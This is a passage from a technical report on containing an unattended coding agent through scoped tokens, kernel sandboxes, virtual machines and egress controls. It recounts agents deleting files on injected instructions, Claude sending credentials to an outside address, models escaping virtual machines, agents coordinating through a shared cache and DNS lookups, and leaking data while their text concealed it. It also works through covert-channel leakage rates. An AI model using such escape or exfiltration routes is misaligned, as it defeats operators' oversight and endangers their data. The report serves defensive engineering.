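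In Hardy's story, the user exploited rights that belonged to the compiler. Similarly, if an agent has standing rights that its users lack, a user may be able to exercise them by asking the agent to act. CoSAI recommends keeping the agent's own rights separate from those it uses on somebody else's behalf, and having services check both. Under CoSAI's payment rule, a person who is not an accounts-payable analyst cannot make payments through the invoice agent.

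The two positions are compatible, since CoSAI also separates who an agent is from what it may do. Anthropic considers it an open question whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of its user, and expects a blend of the two. It refers readers to a project on agent identity and authorization at NIST, the US standards institute, and calls for common identity standards. CoSAI already applies NIST's existing digital identity guidelines to agents, so that a low-risk agent may assert its own identity, while a higher-risk one needs credentials verified by a trusted party. In the overnight job, the token's scope does more to limit what can go wrong than a separate identity, which would mostly help the team interpret the log the next morning.

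### Permissions that outlive their step

An agent may need a file for ten minutes of an overnight run, but a fixed allowlist leaves the file available for the whole run. Santos-Grueiro calls this leftover access "lingering authority". His system PORTICO, described in June 2026, revokes that access as soon as the step that needed it ends.

In one example, the agent starts with access to a source file, that file's test and the command that runs the test. It may edit a second source file for only one step. When the agent requests the second file, PORTICO looks for a matching rule in the task's contract. If it finds one, it issues a handle, a capability tied to that file, the permitted operations and that step. The monitor launches the test run that ends the grant, so the agent cannot end or extend the grant by claiming that it has finished. Afterwards, the handle disappears from the tools offered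 to the model, and PORTICO rejects any attempt to reuse it. The file's name may remain in the model's context, but it no longer gives access to the file.

PORTICO refused every attempt to use an expired permission, but the test's design nearly guaranteed this result, because the comparison system differed only in lacking revocation. The same applies to six further cases in which a live model received hostile instructions to reuse an expired permission. All six forbidden effects occurred without revocation, and none occurred with it. The cases covered file writes, version control and network traffic, so the mechanism is not specific to files, but they do not measure how often agents would misuse old permissions in practice.

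On 37 coding tasks, many of which needed temporary access, PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs (87%), all within the contract, compared with 180 under a fixed allowlist. Each task was run five times. When the agent could not request anything beyond its initial permissions, success fell to 21%. In a supplementary test on real Python projects, PORTICO succeeded in 31 of 42 combinations of contract and model setup, while the version without revocation succeeded in all 42. Santos-Grueiro attributes the gap to contracts that closed access too early or gave no way to reopen it, and to models that did not ask again.

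For most of the safety results, the same contract both set PORTICO's rules and defined a violation. Finding zero violations therefore shows that PORTICO enforced the contract, but not that the contract suited the task. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long contracts take to write. In an unattended run, a permission that closes too early can stop the job, so the contract needs a trusted event, such as the start of a new phase, that can reopen access without a person.

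### What a valid token still allows

In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, first published in August 2026, Leong (2026) tested what scoped tokens can and cannot stop. Leong added two checks to a file-managing agent, both outside the model. The first admits a stored record into the model's context only if it has a valid signature, is recent and has not been used before. The second compares each deletion with a token that names a folder. The software running the agent issues this token before calling the model and never shows it to the model. Leong also compared the files before and after each trial, so the results do not depend on the checks' own reports.

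The 1,350 trials used GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The first check rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records before any model received them. In the other trials, the models tried 83 times to delete something outside a token's folder, and every attempt failed. In 34 of these attempts, the path appeared to be inside the permitted folder but led outside it through a link. Leong's check worked out where each path led. A check of the path's text alone would have allowed all 34.

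In another 42 trials, a legitimate source had signed a record containing a hostile request to delete files inside the token's folder. The agent deleted the files in 31 of them. When Leong raised an output limit that had cut off some of Claude's replies, the number of deletions rose to 36. The signature proved where the record came from, and the token permitted the deletion, but neither showed whether the owner wanted it. This is the confused deputy problem again, even though the agent held only a narrow capability. In this report's terms, the 31 deletions were harm inside the boundary.

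Leong calls the trials a test of whether the checks work correctly, not an estimate of how well they would withstand a determined attacker. Nobody has independently replicated the work, and Leong has released no code. The October revision withdraws the first version's interpretation of its headline results. The checks did not limit which paths the file-listing tool accepted, and they did not cover a code-execution tool named in three calls. That tool did nothing in the test, but a working version would have let the agent bypass the token.

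### Limits on what comes back

A token usually determines whether a call goes through, and the agent then receives the whole reply. The checkpoint that Millstone and colleagues described in August 2026 also filters the reply. The agent never holds the credential for the business system behind the checkpoint, so a broad credential does not by itself give the agent broad access.

Let S be the data owner's ceiling, P the agent's own policy, C the credential, and T(X) the set of exchanges that X permits. The design guarantees that

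T(S, P) ⊆ T(S)

and that every exchange carried out lies in both T(C) and T(S, P). This depends on every call passing through the checkpoint. The surrounding platform must also attach the agent's identity to each call, because an agent that could choose its own identity could escape its stricter policy.

One experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6 added protections in stages. Controlling which calls and records the agent could use prevented every recorded failure in only 46.7% of trials. Removing sensitive fields from permitted records raised this to 69.4%, masking other fields and guarding writes raised it to 88.6%, and masking secrets in the remaining text raised it to 100%. Permission to read a whole record is therefore often too broad if the record contains a field the agent should not see.

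Instructions in the prompt were much less effective than the checkpoint. Across four models, six written rules about handling data cut the share of answers containing an exact protected value from 27.5% to 3.7%. But protected data still entered the agent's context in 52.1% of trials, compared with 55.1% without the rules, and forbidden changes still went through in 5.5%. The checkpoint reduced both rates to zero. A second model that reviewed the agent's messages could not do the same, because it reviewed each message only after the agent had received the data or made the change.

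Some information still got through. In one trial, the agent could not see a set of masked email addresses but could search by them. Each search was individually permitted, but the agent learned something about the addresses from the number of matching rows.

All the trials used simulated versions of two business systems, Jira and ServiceNow. The researchers work at Redpanda, which runs a production version of the checkpoint. They chose tasks in which the policy would usually have to intervene, and only five of the 71 should have passed through unchanged. The drop in completed requests under the checkpoint is therefore a poor guide to how many fewer requests would be completed in ordinary work.

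### Which claims scoped authority supports

For services that check the agent's credentials, scoped authority can support the first of the three claims, that no effect occurs outside the declared boundary. This requires the operator to consider every credential the agent can use, including any it might find. If the billing folder contains a forgotten database password, a narrow token for the code host does not limit what the agent can do to the database. The operator can search the sandbox for such secrets before the run and try a few forbidden actions with each known credential.

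The second claim, that no information leaves except as permitted, needs more than this. Narrower read access reduces the possible loss, because an agent cannot leak data it cannot obtain. But it does not control what the agent does with data it is allowed to read, and the row counts show that even a masked field can reveal information.

Scoped authority cannot establish the third claim, that the principal authorised everything the agent did, because a token does not record why the agent used it. Scoping can still reduce the harm from unwanted actions. If the token covers only one branch and one merge request, the agent might still push a bad upgrade, but a colleague can decline to merge it.

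## Isolating the agent's processes and files

A scoped token limits what the agent can do on other companies' machines. On the machine where the agent runs, the operating system has to keep it within the folders in the declared boundary. The overnight job requires the agent to write a new version number into the billing project's dependency list. Several mechanisms can block that write before it reaches the disk, but each covers only the actions that pass through it.

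### One write, from proposal to disk

The model can propose a file edit in two ways. If it calls the harness's file-editing tool, the harness itself writes the file. If it proposes a shell command, the harness starts a shell, and the shell or a program it starts writes the file. The University of Vermont warns in its guidance on Claude Code that a control on one route does not automatically cover the other.

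On both routes, the program that writes the file must first open it with a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. On Linux, up to four checks can stop the write.

1. The harness compares the tool call with its permission rules and can refuse it before anything runs. For a shell command, it sees only the text of the command.
2. A seccomp filter in the kernel checks what kind of system call the program is making. It can refuse whole categories, such as attaching a new disk. It cannot read the file path, so it cannot allow writes to one folder and forbid them in another.
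3. The kernel looks up the path in the program's mount namespace. A namespace is a private view of part of the system, such as its files, processes or network. If the view leaves out a folder, the program cannot find it, and if the view includes the folder as read-only, the write fails.
4. Landlock, another kernel feature, checks whether the file is in a folder that the program may write to. A program can apply Landlock to itself without administrator rights. Neither it nor any program it starts can loosen the rules afterwards.

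Most operators use a tool that sets up some of these checks for them. Bubblewrap starts a program inside new namespaces on Linux, and Seatbelt enforces a written policy in the macOS kernel. Claude Code's built-in sandbox uses whichever one matches the operating system. The restrictions also apply to any program that a command starts.

### Sharing the host's kernel or adding another

The last three checks run inside the host's kernel, so a flaw there could disable all of them. A container has the same weakness. It packages a program with its own files and gives it separate namespaces, but the program's system calls still go to the kernel that the host and other containers use. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a sandbox for agents, points out that a kernel bug affecting one container therefore affects all of them.

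gVisor puts a second kernel in between. It runs as an ordinary program, intercepts the container's system calls and handles most of them itself, so hostile code has to defeat gVisor before it can do much to the host kernel. A virtual machine goes further and runs a complete guest kernel on simulated hardware. The guest kernel handles the agent's write, and the host sees only activity on a virtual disk or a shared folder. Firecracker produces microVMs, virtual machines with most of the simulated devices removed to leave less code to attack.

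The table combines approximate startup times from Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, with other cost figures from Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*.

| Mechanism | Shared with the host | What must work correctly | Cost | If a kernel is compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubblewrap or Seatbelt | Kernel and any exposed files | Host kernel, policy and the tool that applies it | About 30 ms to start for bubblewrap; very low overhead | The boundary fails |
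| Landlock with seccomp, as in Sandlock | Kernel and any exposed files | Host kernel, policy and supervising program | About 6 ms to start | The boundary fails |
| Container | Kernel and any mounted folders | Host kernel, container software and its configuration | About 300 ms to start; low overhead | The boundary fails, and other containers on the host are exposed too |
| gVisor | Host kernel, mostly reached through gVisor | gVisor and the parts of the host kernel it uses | About 200 ms to start; computation unaffected, simple system calls about 2 times slower, heavy opening and closing of files up to 200 times slower | An attacker who defeats gVisor still has only limited access to the host kernel; a compromised host kernel ends the boundary |
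| MicroVM | Hardware and any shared folders or channels | Processor's virtualisation features, host kernel, virtual machine software and simulated devices | About 100 ms to start; under 5 MiB of extra memory in Firecracker | A compromised guest kernel does not directly compromise the host; a compromised host kernel ends the boundary |

The ranking is not absolute. Anthropic rates both gVisor and virtual machines as excellent when set up correctly. It says a virtual machine is not automatically safer, because its security depends on the software that simulates the hardware. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) considers containers weaker than microVMs but declines to rank Seatbelt against a microVM without a threat model, which states what the attacker can do.

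Performance matters less in overnight runs than in interactive use. A developer notices a 300-millisecond delay if every command needs a new container, but a run of several hours needs only one microVM. gVisor's overhead could be more noticeable, since installing packages often opens and closes many small files. Wang and Zheng also mention compatibility problems with some build tools. The gVisor project (2026) says compatibility has grown significantly and agent harnesses are now well supported. A team can check compatibility with its own project by running one upgrade inside gVisor.

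### Sandlock and the limits of a shared kernel

Sandlock, released in May 2026, lets an operator enforce limits on a program without a second kernel or administrator rights. Wang and Zheng designed it for developers' own computers, where an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. They assume the confined program may be hostile or process hostile data. They trust the host kernel, Sandlock's supervising program and the agent software that starts it. Their threat model excludes kernel vulnerabilities, side channels, attackers who already have special privileges on the machine, and deliberate exhaustion of kernel resources.

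Sandlock uses Landlock and seccomp to enforce rules that can be set before the run, such as which folders a command may write to. Its supervisor handles decisions that depend on what happens during the run. It pauses the relevant system call and then allows it, refuses it or performs it on the program's behalf. For instance, it can cut off the network when package installation ends and the tests begin. If Sandlock cannot make a decision safely, it refuses the operation. It also refuses to start on kernels that lack the Landlock features it needs.

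Sandlock can also hold a command's writes in a separate layer. When the command finishes, the operator can apply the changes, discard them or keep them for inspection. This would let the billing team check the changes before any reached the real folder.

On a Linux workstation, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the startup of a trivial command, and Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock overall. The database Redis ran about as fast inside Sandlock as outside it, while Docker reached about 76% of normal throughput. A short exchange over a network connection that the supervisor has to check took 55 microseconds instead of 20, which is negligible compared with the time a call to a language model takes.

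Sandlock gave the expected result in all ten checks of files, network access and resource limits. The cases were predetermined, so they show that the rules worked as configured, not that Sandlock would withstand an attacker. The benchmarks also omit builds that write thousands of files, where holding back every write would probably add the most overhead. Wang works for Multikernel Technologies, which publishes Sandlock. Wang and Zheng call their evaluation preliminary and say that a microVM "remains the right answer" for hostile workloads from several customers on one machine.

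### Which parts of the agent are inside

Even a strong sandbox doesn't restrict a tool that runs outside it. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands, so it checks just one of the two routes to the dependency list. The other route is through the file tools, which follow the harness's permission rules instead. Anthropic explains that a sandbox rule against reading a folder doesn't stop Claude's own file-reading tool.

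Hooks and local tool servers also run outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. A hook is a command that the harness runs automatically at a set point, such as after every edit. A tool server is a separate program that gives the agent extra tools, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

Shell commands can also run outside the sandbox. The user can exempt certain commands, and by default Claude may propose rerunning a blocked command without the sandbox. In an interactive session with ordinary permissions, a person must approve the retry unless an existing rule allows the command. In the mode that skips permission prompts, the command runs without approval. An operator can disable this retry, and a separate setting stops Claude Code from starting if the sandbox is unavailable. An unattended run needs both settings, but neither extends the sandbox to file tools, hooks or tool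 servers.

By default, sandboxed commands could write only to the project folder but could read almost the whole computer, according to Anthropic's May documentation. The overnight policy allows reading only in the billing folder, so the team would have to block all other reads itself.

Many users run their agents without a sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and in an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of the 68 respondents who used coding agents ran them in one. He treats the figure as anecdotal because the sample was small and he recruited people through his own network, a startup community and his university.

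For unattended work, Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends running the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or the company's separate sandbox runtime, so that one outer boundary covers everything.

This arrangement puts the harness in the same environment as the programs that the agent starts. If one of those programs can alter the harness, the harness's permission rules and logs are no longer reliable. Anderson requires the checker to be tamper-proof, so the outer boundary has to be the enforcement point. The operator should therefore keep the program that builds the sandbox, the sandbox policy and the authoritative log outside that boundary. Anthropic similarly tells users to install its runtime outside every folder that the agent may write to.

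The team also has to test the boundary through the agent itself. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to run a few commands that should fail. A command the user types at Claude Code's own shell prompt usually runs outside the sandbox, so its success or failure does not show the agent's limits.

### Moving Cowork's agent loop out of the virtual machine

Anthropic has tried both placements in Claude Cowork. The first version ran the entire agent loop inside a virtual machine that had access only to the folder the user chose and a folder for Claude's settings. Claude ran as an ordinary Linux user in that machine. No component outside the machine could exempt Claude from these limits, whereas Claude Code's harness determines for each command whether to apply the sandbox.

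Cowork originally ran both the agent loop and code execution inside a virtual machine, so it stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent loop onto the user's computer and left code execution in the virtual machine, so Claude could still respond and help the user fix the problem. Anthropic judged the loss of security to be minimal because the virtual machine still limits the files and network destinations that executed code can reach.

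That reasoning applies to code the agent runs, but not to flaws in the loop itself. The loop processes text from the model and from whatever files the model reads, some of which may be hostile. A flaw in the loop would once have exposed the virtual machine, and might now expose the user's computer. Anthropic also loses the first design's main advantage, which was that it had no outer process.

Anthropic also moved local tool servers out of the virtual machine. Inside it, they were harder to audit, broke when the machine's software changed, and could not work with programs on the user's computer, such as databases. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user installs, and administrators decide which ones to allow. The virtual machine no longer limits what these servers can affect.

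An overnight job gains much less from this change than a desktop product does, because nobody is there to read Claude's explanation if the virtual machine fails. Doing no work is also usually the safest result. The billing team should keep the loop inside the virtual machine and have a small program outside it report that the run never started.

Even the remaining virtual machine made Cowork harder to monitor. Companies use endpoint detection software to look for suspicious activity on employees' computers, but this software cannot detect activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. The team should therefore decide what the host will record before sealing the environment.

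### Which file a path refers to

Most file policies name folders, but a symbolic link (a file that points to another path) can lead outside the folder that contains it. In Leong's file-deletion trials, checking only the path's text would have missed such links. For the same reason, Anthropic tells developers to resolve links before validating paths.

Hard links are more difficult to handle than symbolic links, because a hard link is a second name for the same file and has no separate destination to find. Docker's *Isolation layers* says that its agent sandbox does not follow symbolic links out of the shared folder. But if a file in that folder also has a hard link outside it, the agent can change the outside file while obeying the rule "write only in this folder". Giving the agent a separate copy of the project prevents this.

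Another part of the program could also change a system call's arguments, such as a file path, after a supervisor approves them but before the kernel reads them. Wang and Zheng avoid this for file paths by having Landlock check them inside the kernel. When Sandlock's supervisor needs to inspect a command's arguments, it first freezes every process that could change them, and it refuses the command if it cannot freeze them all.

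### Effects that happen after the run

Some permitted writes have their main effects later. OpenAI warns of this risk with code planted in a Codex project folder. For example, if the agent changes a build script and an engineer builds the project on an ordinary laptop the next morning, the script runs with full access to the laptop's files.

Docker warns that sharing files directly leaves no boundary between the agent's edits and the user's files, even when the agent runs in a microVM. It lists several kinds of files that may run during ordinary development work.

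- Git hooks run during actions such as committing or pushing changes. Git's usual comparison of changes does not show them.
- Build files run when somebody builds or installs the project.
- Editor settings can start tasks when somebody opens the folder.
- Continuous integration (CI) files tell a server what to run when somebody pushes a branch.
- Configuration for coding agents can add commands that run when the next session starts.

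Vendors protect some of these files even inside folders the agent may otherwise change. Anthropic's runtime blocks writes to Git hooks, shell startup files and several of Claude Code's configuration files in the project's top folder. Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox* always blocks changes to Git hooks, shell startup files, SSH settings and the folders where administrators keep their policies. These lists cover well-known cases, but they can't include every file that some program might later treat as instructions.

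Anthropic's list is incomplete even for Claude Code, which needs write access to its configuration folder to run. The runtime doesn't protect every file in that folder that can change Claude Code's behaviour. Unless the operator blocks writes to the unprotected files, one session can leave hooks, permission rules or tool servers that run without a sandbox when the user next starts Claude Code. A job that runs every night should therefore start from a fresh copy of its configuration that the previous run could not have changed.

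Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported several vulnerabilities in Claude Code to Anthropic, three of which let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, Claude Code read a project's settings at startup, including any hooks, and only then asked whether the user trusted the folder, so a hostile project could run its own command before the question appeared. Claude Code now waits for the user to accept before it reads or runs such configuration. Nobody is there to answer the question during an overnight run, so the team should supply all settings from outside the repository and make the harness ignore those inside it.

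A separate copy protects the user's computer better than a list of forbidden files. In Docker's clone mode, the agent can read the original project but edits a private copy inside the microVM. The user then fetches the changes and decides whether to merge them. The agent cannot alter the original, but it can still read everything in it, including password files that Git does not track. *Tracekit Box* uses a new Firecracker microVM for each job and makes a separate decision about each changed file before that file can return to the host. In both systems, the person or rule that approves changes still has to recognise harmful ones.

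The overnight policy ends with a merge request that a colleague reviews, but code from the run may execute before that review. Many companies configure their CI servers to build and test each new branch as soon as it arrives. The agent is not allowed to edit the build configuration, but the server would still run the source code the agent changed and the library version it chose. That code would run outside the sandbox, and if the server holds deployment passwords, the code might be able to read them. The team should either make CI wait for approval or run the branch in another sandbox without secrets, and the declared boundary should cover what happens in CI.

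### Can ordinary isolation hold a capable agent?

In May 2026, Anthropic's engineers reviewed Claude's web interface, Claude Code and Cowork. They reported that the standard isolation mechanisms had held, but that software the company had built around them had flaws. One flaw was in the network filter that let Cowork's files reach an attacker. The engineers conclude that operators should be wary of custom components, because widely used virtual machines and system-call filters have survived far more attacks.

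Three months later, Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reached a less reassuring conclusion. An engineer at the security company told a preview version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber to break out of an ordinary virtual machine on his Linux computer. He counts three escapes, although the first attempt crashed the computer before it succeeded. He updated the software after each escape, and the last one worked against the newest available version of the virtual machine software, partly through previously unreported flaws. Schneier on Security's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) endorsed the result with the comment "It won't work".

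The same model did not escape from Firecracker, but it crashed the host, and the engineer thought it might have escaped with more time. A crash can itself be a breach, because if other teams use the machine, the agent has stopped their work from inside its sandbox, which no row of the overnight policy permits.

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview has reached the ceiling of its public benchmark for container escapes.

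The two accounts differ partly because Anthropic and Trail of Bits were answering different questions. Anthropic describes failures that it found in its products, where most users ask Claude to do ordinary work. Trail of Bits told a specialised model to escape, gave it hours to try and let it do anything inside the virtual machine. The test shows that such a model can escape if a goal, a hostile instruction or its own choice of method leads it to try. It involved one engineer's computer, and it doesn't measure how often an agent upgrading a library would try to escape.

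The test also weakens Anthropic's argument from history. A tool that has survived years of attacks has mostly faced human attackers with limited time. If a model can find new flaws in mature software overnight, that record is a weaker guide to how the software will hold up against the model. Home-made components are no safer, since they have had less scrutiny and may contain simpler mistakes. Both accounts therefore support using well-tested components, but Trail of Bits adds a reason to choose those with the least code and the fewest features exposed to the agent.

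*The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar article by the chief executive of Coder, which makes development environments, argues that a properly configured sandbox would have changed the outcome when OpenAI's agents broke out of an evaluation sandbox in July. He recommends a public scale that grades the strength of each layer from 0 to 4. A layer gets 1 if the confined program can ignore it, 2 if the program cannot get around it but an operator could reconfigure it, and 3 if the kernel enforces it irreversibly. Such a scale would expose many weak products, but it grades the type of enforcement, and two virtual machines of the same type may contain very different numbers of flaws.

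An operator cannot rule out an undiscovered flaw in the layer that confines the agent, unless that layer is a kernel with a mathematical proof of correctness, such as seL4. The claim that no effect occurs outside the boundary therefore depends on specific software, and the operator should record the versions of the host kernel and virtual machine software in use and when each was last updated. Trail of Bits recommends fast updates, few privileges, active monitoring, limited running time and a clean environment for each use. The overnight job already has a deadline and a disk that the company deletes afterwards. Its broker, which holds the master credential, should also run on a different machine from the agent. Otherwise, an agent that escaped the virtual machine could take the credential and do everything that its narrow token was supposed to prevent.

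## Controlling network access and outgoing data

A virtual machine can work as designed and still let data out, because most jobs need to send some traffic outside it. The overnight upgrade has to reach the package registry, the model provider and the code host. Operators usually control this outgoing traffic, or egress, with an allowlist of permitted destinations and block all others.

### One request, step by step

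Suppose the agent runs a command that downloads a new version of a library. The request goes through five steps, and different information is available at each one.

| Step | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | The host name a program asks for | What the program will send there |
| Proxy | Destination, size and timing; the whole request if it decrypts the traffic | Why the agent made the request |
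| Allowlist check | Whatever the proxy can read, often only the host name | Functions and accounts behind that name, unless the rules mention them |
| Credential insertion | The host, and the secret that belongs to it | Whether the principal wants the action |
| Destination | The full request and the account it uses | Which sandbox or task it came from, unless the credential says so |

A name lookup turns a host name into a numerical address. The query itself can carry data out of the sandbox, because it can travel to whoever runs the domain's name servers. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, recounts how OpenAI paused training runs in September after an agent used name lookups to reach an outside chatbot. Docker sends its sandboxes' lookups to an internal resolver that applies the network policy. Sandlock looks up each permitted name once, at the start,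 and keeps that address for the whole run, so nobody can redirect the agent by changing the name's address partway through. But many customers can share one address, and Wang and Zheng warn that an agent may reach an attacker's endpoint at the same address as a legitimate service.

The proxy forwards the sandbox's traffic, and it enforces a policy only if that traffic has no other way out. Some sandboxes only set variables that point programs to a proxy. The scale that TechRadar's contributor recommends gives this arrangement 1 out of 4, because programs can ignore them. Docker instead routes all TCP traffic, which includes most web traffic, through a proxy on the host. It blocks ICMP, the protocol behind "ping", and turns off UDP by default.

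Most web traffic is encrypted end to end, so a proxy has to decrypt it to see more than the host, the volume and the timing. Docker's proxy ends the encrypted connection, reads the host name in the request, applies the policy and re-encrypts the traffic with a certificate the sandbox trusts. Sandlock can restrict requests by method and path as well as by host, but for encrypted traffic this requires a similar certificate. A decrypting proxy handles every secret that passes through it, so it is part of the trusted computing base.

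Decrypting traffic also lets the proxy insert credentials. Willison (2026) describes a hosted sandbox from the software company Deno in which programs see only a placeholder for each secret. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real value in requests to the host assigned to that secret. If the agent sends the placeholder anywhere else, the recipient gets a useless string.

By default, Docker also lets any process in the sandbox use the user's SSH key program on the host to authenticate or sign data. The private key never leaves the host, but the agent can use it wherever it is valid. The billing team should turn this access off, since the overnight job already has its own token with limited permissions.

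### What an allowed domain permits

Write F(d) for everything a client can do through domain d. An allowlist of domains d₁ to dₙ then permits

F(d₁) ∪ F(d₂) ∪ … ∪ F(dₙ)

even if the operator wanted only one function from each. The services' owners can also enlarge these sets without any change to the allowlist.

In the Claude Cowork upload, the malicious file contained the attacker's own key to Anthropic's service, and Claude used that key with the service's ordinary file-storage function. Because of this incident, Anthropic's engineers now describe the allowlist as a grant of capabilities, which includes every function reachable through each listed domain. They had previously thought of it as a filter on destinations.

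Anthropic then added a proxy that accepts only the session's own token, so access is limited to requests with that token rather than open to any request to the domain. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere, since the approved service could otherwise relay requests to unapproved ones.

Anthropic placed this proxy inside the virtual machine, where the agent's code also runs. Only two of the machine's six main isolation mechanisms would still work if an agent gained full control of the guest system, because the other four depend on the guest kernel. The new proxy is presumably not one of those two. If an agent disabled it, the outer filter would again allow the upload because its destination is approved. A proxy on the host could make the same check out of the agent's reach, since the host can also identify which virtual machine opened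 each connection.

Approved domains cause the same problem in browsers. In October 2026, Willison reported on an attack that the security company Parameter Labs had found on ChatGPT's sandbox for small web applications. OpenAI's rules let the page load scripts from only a few domains, but one was YouTube, where a function could return code chosen by the attacker. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability and paid a $5,000 bounty.

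An operator can add rules about methods, paths and accounts to a list of domains. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that logs and refuses every request except GET, the method for fetching a page. The overnight policy has a similar condition for the registry. Allowing only GET requests stops ordinary uploads, but the agent could still put data in the address it requests. If the policy also lists the exact packages and versions, the agent has far fewer addresses to choose from.

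The overnight team's logs need the same detail, recording the account and function behind each request as well as the host. Anthropic warns that after hostile text has led an agent to disclose data, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. The agent's own answers are not reliable evidence either. *Silent Egress* (2026) compared observed network traffic with what agents wrote and found that agents could disclose sensitive data through tool calls while their text gave no sign of it.

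### When the user delivers the attack

In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, an employee was deceived by an email that looked like ordinary collaboration and contained a prompt for Claude. The prompt told Claude to encode cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, and Claude sent them in 24 of 25 tries.

Claude usually resists prompt injection well, but in this exercise the instruction came from the user. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts and 5–6% of cases after 100 adaptive attempts. These rates aren't directly comparable with the exercise's 24 in 25, because the exercise repeated one prompt and may have used another model. Still, a model's resistance to hostile web pages and files is evidently a poor guide to how it handles hostile instructions from a trusted user. A person in the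 loop might not have helped either, since Anthropic thinks a human contractor with the same script would have done the same.

Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment remain effective in this situation. The sandbox can hide the credentials file, and the network filter can block connections to the outside address.

Besides the two environmental limits, a filter that scans outgoing text for credentials might have caught some attempts, although the encoding step would defeat a simple search. A classifier could also block credentials from being sent anywhere, even at the user's request, but it would sometimes miss them. The two environmental limits work every time for the cases they cover, and that reliability matters most in an unattended run.

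The file limit and the egress limit can each cover a gap in the other. The file limit fails when the job needs a secret inside the sandbox, and the egress limit fails when the attacker can receive data through an approved domain, as in Cowork. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* treats egress controls as mandatory but only recommends blocking reads outside the working folder and keeping secrets away from the agent. The February exercise is a good reason to make all three mandatory for an overnight run.

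### Shared services connect separate sandboxes

After the exercise, Anthropic employees shared the working prompt on Slack to discuss it. Somebody then pointed out that some internal agents read Slack, so the team added a canary, a distinctive string that would reveal whether any agent had picked up the text. The shared channel had given those agents a path to the attacker's prompt, though nobody had intended it.

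A package cache can connect agents in the same way. It downloads packages from public registries and keeps copies, so many sandboxes can use it as their only network destination. This keeps each sandbox's allowlist short, but if one agent can store something in the cache that another can read, they can pass messages without a direct connection. If n sandboxes can all read from and write to one cache, it creates n(n − 1) one-way links between them, or 9,900 for 100 sandboxes. OpenAI's agents used such a cache as a message board before their attack on Hugging Face.

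Green argues that these events contain both halves of a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. One half is text that hijacks an agent, and the other is an agent that carries the text to the next agent. In the passage that Willison quotes, Green notes that agents in separate sandboxes left each other instructions in the cache, and "those instructions changed what the recipients did". He then imagines the same thing happening with people's personal agents instead of training runs, and with email, Slack, WhatsApp or shared documents instead of the cache.

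OpenAI's agents did influence each other through a shared service, but a worm that spreads between agents is still a prediction. Green says OpenAI's alignment researchers have released evidence that models will pass on self-replicating prompt injections, though he has not seen one in the wild. The agents at OpenAI were also working on similar tasks and had reason to cooperate, while a worm would have to take over agents whose principals want something else.

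The argument depends on agents writing text that other agents can read. Suppose the billing team uses a trusted program to fill a store with approved packages before the run, and gives every sandbox read-only access. Agents then cannot put instructions in the store, so a worm cannot spread through it.

An ordinary cache is harder to make read-only, because the first request for a package also writes it to the cache. Another sandbox may be able to tell from a faster reply that somebody has already fetched the package. Two agents that have agreed on a code could use this to exchange a little information and coordinate. It could not hijack an agent that doesn't know the code, because a fast reply contains no instructions, so Green's worm cannot spread without shared text.

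Removing every shared write is harder than fixing the cache. Docker gives each sandbox its own network and blocks direct communication between sandboxes, but by default supported agents share a store of "skills", which are instruction files for particular kinds of task. If agents can write to that store, a worm could spread through it more effectively than through any package cache, because other agents load its contents as guidance. Settings files are another route. In *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, Willison describes how the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that attackers could trick coding agents on one computer into loosening each other's restrictions. Many agents can no longer edit their own settings, but that protection does not cover another product's settings.

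Agents may also write to shared locations that the operator doesn't run. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that some OpenAI agents used public wiki pages as message boards. An allowlist that excluded the wikis would have prevented this, but a read-only package store would not have.

Some shared writes are the purpose of the job. The overnight agent exists to write a merge request, which another agent may read the next day. A colleague's review comes in between if later agents see only merged changes, but agents that read open merge requests and comments take in text that nobody has checked. The billing team can limit later agents to merged changes without losing much. A personal agent that answers email cannot be limited in a similar way, because its job is to read strangers' messages and write to other people, so Green's argument applies to it almost fully.

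### Covert channels in permitted traffic

Permitted traffic can also carry information through covert channels, which are features not intended for that purpose. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) lists many possible channels in an agent's messages, including invisible characters, the order of data fields, send times and tiny changes in pixel colour.

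The possible leakage is the number of messages multiplied by the information in each. If an agent sends n messages an hour, and the recipient can distinguish k forms of each message, the agent can disclose at most

n × log₂ k bits per hour.

Suppose the overnight agent makes 50 downloads an hour and can choose among 16 versions of a library each time. Each choice can carry 4 bits (log₂ 16), so the agent can disclose 200 bits an hour. It could leak a 128-bit encryption key in about 38 minutes, and 1,600 bits, enough for twelve such keys, in an eight-hour run.

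The team could have the proxy fix the version, which removes those four bits. If the registry's operator can still tell whether each request came early or late, one bit per request remains, and sending the key takes a little over two and a half hours. With a limit of ten requests an hour, the agent could disclose at most 80 bits in a night. The proxy has to enforce this limit, because one shell command can send thousands of requests and the policy's cap of 400 tool calls would not prevent that.

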